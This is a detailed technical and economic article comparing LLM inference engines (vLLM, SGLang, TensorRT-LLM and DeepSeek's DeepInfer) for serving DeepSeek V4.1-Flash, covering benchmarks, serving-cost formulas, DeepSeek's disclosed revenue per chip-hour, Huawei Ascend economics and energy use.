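vLLM started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and its best-known idea is paged memory. Earlier engines typically reserved one continuous stretch of chip memory for each request, long enough for the longest text it might reach, and much of that space stayed empty. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks, often 16 tokens long, and gives a request another block only when its text needs one. A table records where each request's blocks are, so they don't have to be next to each other.

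On the A100 from the earlier examples, Qwen2.5-7B leaves about 66 GB for KV caches. If every request reserves room for 32,000 tokens, only 35 requests fit. Paged memory fits about 135 if requests average 8,500 tokens, and the larger batch lowers the cost of each token.

The PyTorch Foundation now hosts vLLM, and companies do much of the work on it. At a meetup in Singapore, engineers from Inferact, Nvidia and Alibaba Cloud presented faster prefill and kernels written by AI agents (Simpson, *vLLM Singapore Meetup*, 2026). Inferact is the company that vLLM's team started, and SGLang's team has one called RadixArk. Each company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026).

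SGLang became known for storing caches in a prefix tree. The trunk might hold the instructions at the start of every user's prompt, while each branch holds one conversation. For a new prompt, SGLang follows the tree until the text no longer matches, reuses the cache up to that point and adds a branch for the rest. When memory runs out, it deletes the ends of branches that no request has used recently, so the shared instructions last longest. In April, LMSYS added a version called ShadowRadix for DeepSeek's V4 models, which keep several kinds of cache.

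Paged memory and prefix reuse are no longer reasons to choose between vLLM and SGLang, because both engines now have both.

TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia chips. In its original design, an operator had to compile the model before using it. The compiler merged operations and tested kernels to find the fastest for one type of chip, and the compiled model had a maximum batch size and prompt length. To change the chip or raise either limit, the operator had to compile the model again. Newer versions skip this step by default and run the model through PyTorch, but they still rely on kernels that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips.

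Such specialized kernels can fail when a new model has a different shape. V4-Pro represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, but one TensorRT-LLM kernel could handle only lists of 4,096, the length V4-Flash uses. At first the engine stopped with an error. Shan and colleagues recount that Nvidia's engineers then removed the check that raised it without adding support for longer lists. TensorRT-LLM no longer crashed, but it produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis traced the fault and finished a fix nine days after the model's launch. vLLM and SGLang had both run V4-Pro on Nvidia chips from the first day.

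### What DeepInfer took from its rivals

DeepInfer's code still resembles vLLM's. In vLLM, Python programs run offline jobs through the `LLM` class in `entrypoints/llm.py`, and *DeepInfer* describes a class, file and folder with the same names in DeepSeek's repository. A team that already runs offline jobs on vLLM may therefore have to change little in its scripts. It should still check every option, because DeepSeek has developed its copy separately for more than two years.

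The scheduler's name and method suggest SGLang's influence. TensorRT-LLM's influence is harder to identify from outside because all these engines now use fused kernels and CUDA graphs.

vLLM has changed a great deal since DeepSeek copied it. DeepInfer lacks vLLM's API server, its range of models and its support for AMD chips. In exchange, DeepSeek could design everything in DeepInfer around one model and the way its own service runs it.

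### Features compared

| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | V4.1-Flash only | Many, including V4.1-Flash | Many, including V4.1-Flash | Many, including V4-Pro |
| Chips | Nvidia SM100, Huawei Ascend 950 | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and others | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and others | Nvidia |
| Live serving | No API server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cache storage between requests | Withheld | Chip memory, main memory, disk or shared store | Chip memory, main memory or shared store | Chip memory or main memory |
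| Separate prefill and decode | Partly built | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | DSpark | DSpark and other methods | DSpark and other methods | Several methods |
| Identical outputs | Batch invariance, only on Nvidia chips at release | Batch-invariant mode | Deterministic mode | Some repeatable kernels, which need testing under load |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

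The chip entries describe each engine as a whole, but not every model runs on every chip. For V4.1-Flash, vLLM's developers have verified Nvidia chips from the H100 to the GB300 and AMD chips from the MI300X to the MI355X. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run the earlier V4-Flash model on Huawei's older A2 and A3 machines. The model fits on a single machine with eight chips, and DSpark works on these machines from version 0.25.0.

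A "yes" in the table can also hide practical problems. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the exact settings that the benchmarking company uses in its hardware tests, and the comments beside them are useful to anyone who wants to run V4.1-Flash on vLLM:

- On two B200s, Artificial Analysis turned off DSpark's variable checking because it had crashed vLLM at high load on B300 and GB300 chips. On AMD chips, vLLM doesn't support variable checking at all.
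- On H200s, DSpark's draft model left no room for the KV cache at the default limit of a million tokens. Artificial Analysis had to lower the limit to 262,144.
- On eight H100s, memory was so tight with DSpark that Artificial Analysis allowed only 64 requests at a time.

The page features 20 setups for V4.1-Flash, of which 18 use vLLM and two use SGLang. Nvidia submitted eight, six with vLLM and two with SGLang. Some also use Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating several copies of an engine, which can be vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. Nvidia has an incentive to show its chips at their best, so its choice of vLLM and SGLang suggests that TensorRT-LLM wasn't the best way to run this model in the autumn of 2026.

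These setups are also much smaller than DeepSeek's. Several use only two chips and keep the model's lookup tables in the server's main memory, so a company can test vLLM on V4.1-Flash for a few dollars an hour before considering DeepSeek's smallest efficient deployment, which uses 128 chips.

### What DeepSeek's own speed figures compare

DeepSeek's published figures don't show whether DeepInfer is faster than vLLM or SGLang. They come from tests on Nvidia chips, and the clearest one, a 6% gain in throughput, compares DeepInfer with and without variable checking.

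The figure of 155 trillion tokens a day is for a whole cluster. That is about 1.8 billion tokens per second, but the speed per chip can't be calculated without the number of chips.

Test results from other engines are hard to compare with the 230 tokens per second that users of DeepSeek's service receive. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports a speed almost four times as high on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips. But that test had only one agent, while DeepSeek's service shares its chips among many users.

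Apparently nobody outside DeepSeek had published a speed test of DeepInfer by early December 2026, so any claim that it beats vLLM or SGLang is a guess. There is some reason to believe it, since DeepSeek tuned the engine to V4.1-Flash and has run it at enormous scale. But DeepSeek also gave the other projects many of its fastest kernels, so any advantage may be small.

### Speed tests of the other engines

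Outsiders have run many tests of vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM on DeepSeek's models, but few compare the engines fairly. The table below gives four examples.

| Tested by | Model and engine | Chips | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's developers | V4-Pro on SGLang | GB300 | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out, about 50 tokens per second for each user | 11,200 tokens per second per chip |
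| SemiAnalysis | V4-Pro on vLLM | B200 | 50 tokens per second for each user | About 1,085 tokens per second per chip |
| Helix | V4-Flash on SGLang and vLLM | 8 RTX PRO 6000 cards | Coding agents | 653 tokens per second on SGLang and 946 on vLLM, for all eight cards |
| doubleAI | V4.1-Flash on doubleAI's own setup and vLLM | B200 | Recorded coding sessions | Three times vLLM's peak throughput |

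#### Results on different chips

In the first two rows, SGLang's result is ten times vLLM's at the same target speed for each user, but this doesn't show that SGLang is ten times as fast, because the hardware and setup also differ. The GB300 is a newer chip than the B200, and its rack connects 72 chips with fast links, while B200s usually come in groups of eight. The SGLang run also used separate prefill and decode machines and speculative decoding. PyTorch published the first figure directly, while the second is calculated from Shan and colleagues' report of nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, at 2.17 kilowatts per chip.

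Both sources are more useful for showing how fast an engine can improve. SGLang's throughput was 2,200 tokens per second per chip when DeepSeek released V4 in April, and had risen fivefold by June. Part of that gain came from a different layout. According to Shan and colleagues, SGLang's early setup spread the experts over eight chips and gave each decode group one or two prefill groups, while a later one used 16 chips and four to twelve prefill groups. vLLM's throughput rose by two thirds in about six weeks on the same B200 hardware.

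This matters to a company that plans to build a service around DeepInfer. In the earlier example with 128 chips, a 5% advantage took 20 months to repay the engineers' work, but a rival engine could close a gap that size in a few weeks. Most of the gains on V4 came soon after its launch, when the software was still rough, so vLLM and SGLang may now improve more slowly on V4.1-Flash. But the single-agent speed in EconoTimes' report rose from 596 to 848 tokens per second in about a month.

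#### Results on the same chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, the largest public test of inference speed, and publishes its code and results. Many buyers most want to see vLLM and SGLang compared on the same chip, but Shan and colleagues declined to put the two on one graph in SemiAnalysis's article on V4, to avoid another public quarrel between the projects' supporters.

They did compare TensorRT-LLM with the open-source engines on B200s and B300s. Once TensorRT-LLM worked properly, it was faster than its rivals with large batches, but it tended to be slower when each user received tokens quickly. It therefore suits bulk work better than it suits a chat service that promises fast answers. SGLang on GB300s had the lowest cost for the same model at 50 tokens per second for each user, at $0.156 per million output tokens, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000.

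Helix, a company that runs its own coding agents, compared engines on RTX workstation cards, which DeepInfer doesn't support. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* (2026) reports that its production service began on a small engine called DwarfStar, which produced 122 tokens per second. After Helix moved to SGLang and then to vLLM, the same eight cards produced almost eight times as many. vLLM was 45% faster than SGLang. But SGLang needed an unofficial patch to run on these cards, and vLLM had extra software of its own, so the result reflects the state of support for RTX cards in August more than the engines in general.

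The most relevant test for DeepInfer's users is in doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), because it ran V4.1-Flash on a chip that DeepInfer supports. doubleAI used its optimization system, Maxwell, to tune the serving software for B200s. With more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, the tuned software gave each user answers twice as fast as vLLM did. It also outperformed SGLang at every load from one to 1,024 agents.

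doubleAI wants to sell this service, and it chose how to set up the engines it beat, so its figures probably flatter Maxwell. Even a much smaller gain would be important, though. It would mean that general engines still waste a lot of a B200's capacity on V4.1-Flash, and that an engine written for this one model, as DeepInfer is, could in principle be well ahead of them.

#### Results with agents

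doubleAI used SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) values its dataset at $3 million and releases the benchmark under Apache 2.0, so anyone can repeat the tests. Most prompt tokens in AgentX can come from the cache, so an engine with good cache storage has a large advantage that wouldn't appear in a test with unrelated prompts.

In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the two best Nvidia setups for V4-Pro were TensorRT-LLM on GB300s and vLLM on GB200s. They were closer in how fast tokens arrived than in the wait for the first token. Because the chips differ as well as the engines, these results can't show which engine is better, but they do show that TensorRT-LLM had recovered from its poor start.

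Throughput results for agent workloads can look much higher than others if the tester counts input tokens as well as output tokens. For a request with 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, counting both makes throughput look about 200 times as high as counting output alone. In a test with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, it looks nine times as high. A buyer should find out which tokens the seller counted before comparing an advertised "tokens per second" figure with any other.

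### A test that would settle the matter

A fair test of DeepInfer would run it, vLLM and SGLang on the same B200s with the same weights. DeepInfer can't currently run the AgentX benchmark, because AgentX sends requests to a live service and depends heavily on stored caches. It would be simplest to start with an offline test, since all three engines can process a fixed set of prompts from a Python program. The tester could give each engine the same several thousand unrelated prompts and record how many output tokens it produces per chip per second.

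Even an offline test should also measure the speed for each user, by limiting the batch to 32, 128 and 512 requests in turn and recording the time between tokens at each size. An engine that outperforms the others only with 512 requests may be the wrong choice for a chat service.

Several settings could distort the result. DSpark and bounded replay should be on in all three engines or off in all three, and all three should use the same number formats. The model also has to do the same amount of reasoning on each engine. V4.1-Flash sets this on a scale up to 100, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that "high" means 75 on DeepSeek's API but 50 on vLLM. If a tester chose "high" everywhere, one engine might finish tasks sooner only because it had less to write. Setting the number directly avoids this.

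The test needs both a small and a large cluster, because DeepInfer's design for wide expert parallelism can't help much on eight chips but might on 128, with 64 of them for decode. At $4 per chip per hour, a day's testing would cost $768 on eight chips and about $12,300 on 128. Developers of each engine should have a chance to tune its settings, since the results for V4-Pro show that a change of layout can matter more than the choice of engine. DeepInfer lacks code for moving caches between machines, so the tester would have to supply it or run prefill and decode on the same chips in all three engines.

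If DeepInfer won clearly, the next test would be AgentX. Someone would first have to add an API server and a cache store to DeepInfer, so the result would partly measure that new code. AgentX would still be the right test for a company that serves agents, because it would have to build the same parts.

A company that can't wait for such a test could run the offline part on eight chips with its own prompts. If DeepInfer isn't faster there, a small operator has little reason to go further.

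### How the rival projects responded

Neither the vLLM team nor the SGLang team seems to have published a direct reply to DeepInfer or announced that it copied DeepInfer's code. They had less reason to react because both engines already ran V4.1-Flash and used most of the techniques that DeepSeek described.

vLLM has already made DSpark, DeepSeek's method for drafting tokens, useful to more people than DeepInfer can, because DeepInfer supports it only with DeepSeek's own model. Three days after DeepInfer's release, vLLM (2026) announced support for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a model from another Chinese company that uses DSpark, on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350 series.

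The rivals also depend on DeepSeek's kernels. One of Nvidia's vLLM setups for V4.1-Flash runs the experts through a DeepGEMM kernel that combines their calculations with the exchange of data between chips. In June, vLLM's plans for V4 included adding the second version of DeepEP and DeepSeek's TileKernels. SGLang used DeepGEMM's combined kernel for V4 from the start.

All four engines have the same license, so the vLLM and SGLang teams may copy code from DeepInfer as long as they keep the required notices. The code for Huawei's Ascend 950 is perhaps the most attractive part, because few engineers outside China have worked with that chip. Whole features would be harder to copy, because vLLM and SGLang have to support many models, and code that assumes the exact design of V4.1-Flash may not fit into them without a rewrite.

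If DeepInfer contains a faster kernel, it will probably reach vLLM or SGLang eventually, and companies using that engine will get the improvement with an ordinary update.

### Which engine suits which user

vLLM is the safest first choice for a company that wants to offer V4.1-Flash through an API on Nvidia chips. Its developers have verified it on the widest range of chips for this model, and the company can copy a working setup from Artificial Analysis instead of starting from nothing. It also suits anyone who expects to change models often, since a new open-weight model is likely to run on vLLM soon after its launch.

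SGLang is close enough that a company with more than a few machines should test both. It did very well with V4-Pro on GB300 racks, and it can keep agents' caches in either HiCache or a Mooncake store. Some of its setups for V4.1-Flash still need a nightly build, an automatically produced version that is less fully tested than a regular release. A cautious operator might wait for a regular release that supports them.

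The choice on AMD chips is less clear than it was in June, when Shan and colleagues found that vLLM had improved much more slowly than SGLang at running V4-Pro on them. But all three AMD setups that Artificial Analysis features for V4.1-Flash use vLLM, so owners of these chips should try both engines on that model.

TensorRT-LLM best suits a large operator that will run one established model on Nvidia chips for many months and cares more about total output than about each user's speed. Such an operator has time to tune it and enough chips to benefit from a small gain. TensorRT-LLM's trouble with V4-Pro is a good reason not to depend on it in the first weeks after a new model's release.

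DeepInfer is worth trying for bulk work with V4.1-Flash on B200s. The missing API server and cache store hardly matter for such work, and if DeepInfer is slower than vLLM, a team that started from vLLM can go back to its old scripts. DeepInfer may also interest researchers who need exactly repeatable outputs for reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek designed its kernels for that purpose and reports little loss of speed.

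Owners of Ascend 950 chips have the strongest reason to choose DeepInfer, since DeepSeek is buying the same chips for its own service. They will still have to build the parts that DeepInfer lacks for a live service. On Nvidia chips, building those parts is worth considering only for a very large operator with experienced engineers, and only after DeepInfer has outperformed vLLM and SGLang on that operator's traffic.

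## Calculating what it costs to serve a model

Whichever engine a company chooses, it can estimate the cost of its tokens with one formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip × 1,000,000 / tokens per chip per hour

Morph's *InferenceX, explained* describes a test with recorded agent sessions in which a B300 running Moonshot's Kimi K3 processed 6,083 tokens per second, or 21.9 million per hour, at an estimated $0.10 per million. Those figures imply that the chip cost about $2.19 an hour, which is probably closer to what a large cloud company pays to own a B300 than to what its customers pay to rent one.

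龙's *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* gives a range of $1.50 to $4 an hour for chip rental outside China in October 2026, without separating Blackwell chips from older ones. The examples below use the top of that range, $4, because DeepInfer's Nvidia version needs Blackwell chips.

Prefill and decode need separate calculations because their speeds differ so much. 龙 reports DeepSeek's peak speeds for V4.1-Flash as 80,000 tokens per second per chip in prefill and 16,000 in decode. "New input" in the table means prompt tokens not in the cache.

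| | Tokens per chip per hour | Chip cost per million | DeepSeek's off-peak price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 288 million | $0.014 | $0.15 |
| Output | 57.6 million | $0.069 | $0.60 |

At full speed, then, renting the chip costs about a tenth of what DeepSeek charges.

The speed an operator promises each user can change the calculated cost several times over. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that running V4-Pro at 200 tokens per second for each user, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, costs $1.41 per million tokens on a B300 and $5.92 on a GB200. None of the chips SemiAnalysis tested could reach that speed in long agent sessions.

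### Idle time, storage, network and staff

That formula assumes that customers use every chip all the time, and it counts no costs besides the chips. A fuller one is

cost per million tokens = (*c* + *f*/*n*) × 1,000,000 / (*u* × *t*)

where *c* is the hourly cost of a chip with its share of storage and network, *f* is the hourly cost of staff, *n* is the number of chips, *u* is the share of capacity that customers use, and *t* is the number of tokens per chip per hour at full load.

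Suppose a company rents 128 chips at $4 per chip-hour, and storage and network add 10%. It employs four engineers at $250,000 a year each, which adds $114 an hour, or $0.89 per chip-hour. The total is $5.29 per chip-hour. A million output tokens then cost $0.09 at full use and $0.46 at 20% use, which closes most of the gap to DeepSeek's price of $0.60. With 2,000 chips, the same four engineers would add only $0.06 per chip-hour, although a cluster of that size would probably need more engineers.

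A company that buys its chips has to count depreciation, interest, power and space instead of rent. These costs can be high even for a specialist. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and still lost $626 million, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. Depreciation, amortization and net interest equaled 79% of its revenue.

### What DeepSeek's $38 measures

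When DeepSeek released DeepInfer, it said that one cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day and that revenue came to $38 per chip per hour. News reports disagree about what the revenue figure is based on. Riley says off-peak pricing, while 卜淑情 says the off-peak price of electricity.

Riley is right. DeepSeek's phrase, repeated in 刘's *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* (2026), is "按谷价" ("at the off-peak price"), with no mention of electricity. The price of electricity affects DeepSeek's costs, but it can't change the value of the tokens sold. DeepSeek's API, however, has had an off-peak price since 16 August, as Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports, and 腾讯科技 explicitly bases the $38 on it.

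According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, off-peak rates are half of peak rates, and peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, Monday to Friday. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the same hours for the newer model. They make up 35 of the week's 168 hours, so traffic spread evenly over the week would cost customers 21% more than the off-peak rate. On that assumption, the list price of the same tokens would be about $46 per chip-hour. (Yotta Labs also reports that DeepSeek dropped its plan to send V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash before it took effect, so V4-Pro is still available at its old prices.)

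DeepSeek did not necessarily receive the $38. 腾讯科技 calls it theoretical billing because DeepSeek did not disclose what share of the traffic came from paying customers. DeepSeek also did not disclose the cluster's hardware or costs.

Revenue per chip-hour is also a poor measure of efficiency, since it changes with prices. Until August, V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens at any hour. Then the off-peak price rose to $0.66, so each off-peak output token brought in 2.4 times as much revenue without any improvement in the software.

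### Whether the 155 trillion includes cached tokens

DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached input tokens and fifty times as much for new ones, so the size of the cluster depends on how many of the 155 trillion tokens came from the cache.

Judging by the storage figures that 卜淑情 reports, the 155 trillion tokens must include a great many cached ones, unless DeepSeek saves only a small part of what it computes. If all of them were new, at 890 bytes each, DeepSeek would have to save 138 million GB every day. Its storage cluster keeps agents' data for three days, but it holds only about 113 million GB and would be full in less than a day. It would also have to write almost 1,500 GiB per second on average, well above its peak of about 850.

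DeepSeek's figures from December support the same conclusion. According to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026), 97.2% of input tokens in a two-hour sample of traffic on Huawei chips came from the cache.

An investment researcher who posts on X as Zephyr assumed a similar mix in October. In his estimate, which 龙 describes, 97% of all tokens are cached input, 2% are new input and 1% are output. The average off-peak price per million tokens is then

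0.97 × $0.003 + 0.02 × $0.15 + 0.01 × $0.60 = $0.0119

Half of the revenue comes from the 1% of tokens that the model writes, and about a quarter each from cached and new input. (大G看科技 divides the revenue between cached and new input alone, which overstates the share of both.)

At the peak speeds in the first table, a chip serving this mix of traffic would bring in $49 an hour. Zephyr says production reaches about 80% of benchmark performance, which would lower that to $39. This is close to DeepSeek's $38, so the company's speeds, prices and revenue are at least consistent with one another.

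### How many chips the cluster has

A chip that brings in $38 an hour brings in $912 a day. If the average price per million tokens is *p*, the number of chips is

155,000,000 × *p* / 912

At $0.01 the cluster has 1,700 chips, and at $0.035 it has 5,950. Zephyr's mix gives about 2,020. With 97.2% of input cached and output still 1% of the total, the cluster has about 2,220. Ignoring the cache and pricing every token as new input would give 25,500.

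With 2,020 chips, each chip handles about 890,000 tokens per second. This is possible, even though it is far more than a chip can compute, because only 3% of the tokens, or about 27,000 per second, need prefill or decode. The rest are cached. At $4 per chip-hour, the cost is $0.0013 per million tokens including cached tokens, or $0.042 excluding them. A company comparing its costs with DeepSeek's could be off by a factor of 33 if it doesn't count cached tokens the same way.

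DeepSeek also reports that the service takes about 0.4 seconds on average to return the first token and then writes 230 tokens per second, according to 董道力. Artificial Analysis measured a similar speed from outside in September, 214 tokens per second, but a longer wait of 1.17 seconds for the first token, as Yotta Labs reports. The longer wait may include network delay, and test prompts are less likely than real conversations to be in DeepSeek's cache. A company without stored caches can expect a wait closer to 1.17 seconds, or longer if its prompts are long.

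### The same calculation in February 2025

DeepSeek published similar figures once before, for the service that ran its V3 and R1 models. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) reports that over 24 hours the service processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The Decoder reports that the service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, these would cost $87,072 for the day.

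| | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All V3 and R1 traffic | One V4.1-Flash cluster |
| Chips | 1,814 H800s | About 2,000 (estimate) |
| Tokens per day | 776 billion | 155 trillion |
| New input and output per day | 434 billion | About 4.7 trillion (estimate) |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second | 230 tokens per second |
| Theoretical revenue per chip-hour | $12.91 | $38 |

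Total tokens rose 200-fold, but most of that increase came from the cache. Each chip did about ten times as much work. Some of that gain came from newer chips and some from the model, since V4.1-Flash has fewer than half as many active parameters as V3. DeepInfer's techniques explain only part of the rest, since the withheld cache storage and load balancing also help.

The gain in speed for each user is perhaps more surprising. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* attributed DeepSeek's low costs in 2025 partly to its very large batches, which made users wait so that the company could keep more chips for research. By 2026 DeepSeek was generating tokens ten times as fast for each user while still getting more work from each chip.

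If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token it served that day in 2025, its revenue would have been $562,027. The theoretical profit was 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports that DeepSeek warned at the time that its real revenue was "substantially lower", because V3 cost customers less than R1, people used the website and the app for free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night.

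The $87,072 cost was also favorable because it covers only the chips that were serving users at the time. At night, DeepSeek moved idle machines to research and training. A company that rents 128 chips just for inference pays for them even during quiet hours.

All of this is a reason to distrust the profit margins people calculated from the $38. Zephyr subtracted a rent of $1.50 to $6 per chip-hour and got a margin of 84% to 96%, but he left out storage, staff, free users and the cost of training the model. According to APPSO's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026), he also argued that any second-tier host could now earn more than 90% on its own chips. That is very unlikely, because such a host would first have to replace the missing parts and find enough traffic, and if many hosts managed it, competition would push the price down.

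### What a Huawei chip earns

In December, DeepSeek published revenue figures for its service on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. An Ascend chip brings in 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed rival. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, suspects the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. At the exchange rate APPSO used in October, about 253 yuan for $38, the two figures are about $18 and $48.

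The ratio is plausible. 大G看科技 gives speeds of 26,000 and 78,000 tokens per second, apparently for prefill, and 赵 found a similar gap in the speeds DeepSeek lists for its attention kernels. But the rival's $48 is a quarter more than the $38 from October, so the two disclosures probably assume different loads or traffic. The Ascend result also comes from only two hours on one type of machine, and DeepSeek calculated what the chips would earn at 80% load instead of measuring it.

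Requests averaged 98,000 tokens. Half received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and 90% within 459 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at 138 tokens per second, well below the 230 that DeepSeek reported for its service in October.

An Ascend chip saves money if its hourly cost is less than 37% of its rival's. If the rival rents for $4 an hour, the limit is $1.48. DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 chips for $2.56 billion is $16,000 per chip, or $0.46 an hour over four years of constant use. That leaves about $1 an hour for power, network, space and interest, which may well be enough. Other buyers may not get DeepSeek's price.

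### Renting 128 chips or buying from the API

At $4 per chip-hour, the 128 chips of DeepSeek's smallest efficient deployment cost $12,288 a day to rent. With the storage, network and staff from the earlier example, the total is about $16,300 a day, or $5.9 million a year.

The table compares this with the price of the same tokens from DeepSeek's API at off-peak rates. "Fully used" means as busy as DeepSeek's own cluster, where each chip handles $38 worth of tokens an hour. The last two rows show the result if the newcomer gets half as much work out of each chip, which seems more realistic for a company without DeepSeek's engineers.

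| | Same tokens from the API, per day | Own cluster, per day | Own cost as a share of the API price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's speed, fully used | $116,700 | $16,300 | 14% |
| DeepSeek's speed, 20% used | $23,300 | $16,300 | 70% |
| Half the speed, fully used | $58,400 | $16,300 | 28% |
| Half the speed, 20% used | $11,700 | $16,300 | 139% |

The cluster breaks even when the same tokens would cost $16,300 a day from the API. The number of requests this takes depends on the price of a typical request. A prompt of 8,000 new tokens with a 500-token answer costs $0.0015 off-peak. So does a coding agent's call with 142,000 tokens of history, 96% of it cached, and a 444-token answer. At that price, the cluster breaks even at about 11 million requests a day, or an average of 125 per second. That is 92 billion tokens a day for the short prompts and 1.5 trillion for the agent calls.

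The agent's figure assumes that the company's own cluster can reuse caches as well as DeepSeek's does, but DeepInfer doesn't include the storage for this. Without it, the 64 prefill chips would have to process all 142,000 tokens for every call. Even at DeepSeek's peak speed, they could handle only 3.1 million calls a day. The same calls would cost about $4,800 through the API, and the cluster would cost more than three times that. More traffic wouldn't lower the cost per call, because the prefill chips would already be full.

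Several things can move the break-even point:

- At $2 per chip-hour, it falls to about $9,500 a day.
- A company whose users all work Beijing office hours pays DeepSeek's peak rates, so it needs only half as many requests to break even.
- Other hosts may charge less than DeepSeek. Wright found V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter at a fifth of DeepSeek's off-peak price for output, and a company that can buy at such prices needs far more traffic to justify its own chips.
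- DeepSeek can change its prices at any time, as it did in August, while a company may have signed a rental contract for a year or more.

A cluster much smaller than the one DeepSeek calls the smallest efficient deployment may be more economical. One machine with eight B200s costs $768 a day at the same rent. Storage and networking add 10%, and half of one engineer's time brings the total to about $1,200 a day. The machine breaks even at roughly 800,000 of the short requests a day, or nine per second. If traffic is steady, each chip has to reach only about 15% of DeepSeek's peak speed to handle that many.

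The main financial risk for a host of any size is underusing its chips. APPSO claims that smaller hosts use their chips so little that their token sales don't cover the electricity, and that some secretly substitute cheaper models. It offers no data, but the last row of the table shows how easily a host could lose money at DeepSeek's prices. Some companies will still run a model themselves when it costs more than the API, because they can't send their data to an outside service.

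### Cheaper inference and total energy use

According to Global Times, DeepSeek says that an inference framework's efficiency directly determines an AI service's power consumption. This is true for a fixed amount of work, because if better software lets a chip process more tokens per second at about the same power, each token takes less energy.

For example, Shan and colleagues measured a two-thirds rise in vLLM's throughput per megawatt for V4-Pro on B200s, which means about 40% less energy per token. DeepSeek hasn't published a comparable measurement for DeepInfer.

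A 40% saving in energy per token reduces total energy use only if the number of tokens grows by less than two thirds. If it grows by more than that, total energy use rises. When a cheaper service attracts more use, the extra use cancels out some of the saving, which economists call a rebound effect.

DeepSeek's own growth has far exceeded that threshold. In October 2026, a single cluster computed about 11 times as many new tokens a day as the whole V3 and R1 service did in February 2025. If that cluster has about 2,000 B200s, each using 2.17 kilowatts including cooling and other overhead, it draws about 4.4 megawatts. DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 Ascend chips, mainly for inference, which is about 80 times as many chips as the cluster is estimated to have. It probably wouldn't have ordered so many if it expected better software to reduce its need for computing.

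Spending has also grown in the rest of the industry. 腾讯科技 cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's spending on inference computing rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025. It also cites a September 2026 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that consumers worldwide spend $40 billion a year on AI, up from $12 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the share of American adults who use AI rose only from 61% to 64%, so most of the growth probably came from heavier use. Spending is an imperfect guide to energy use, but OpenAI's inference spending rose more than fourfold while tokens were getting cheaper, which suggests that the number of tokens grew even faster.

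It is harder to show that lower prices caused the growth, because models also became more useful and agents consume far more tokens than chatbots. DeepSeek's price increase in August might have been a natural test, but the company replaced V4-Flash with a better and somewhat cheaper model less than a month later. By early December its models had led OpenRouter's weekly ranking for six weeks in a row, with 100 trillion tokens in the latest week, according to 大G看科技. Their lead could be due to price, quality or both.

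Total energy use for inference will therefore probably keep rising, with or without DeepInfer. A company that labels a fixed set of documents each night will use less electricity if its engine gets faster, but one that sells agents may use the same improvement to let them work longer.
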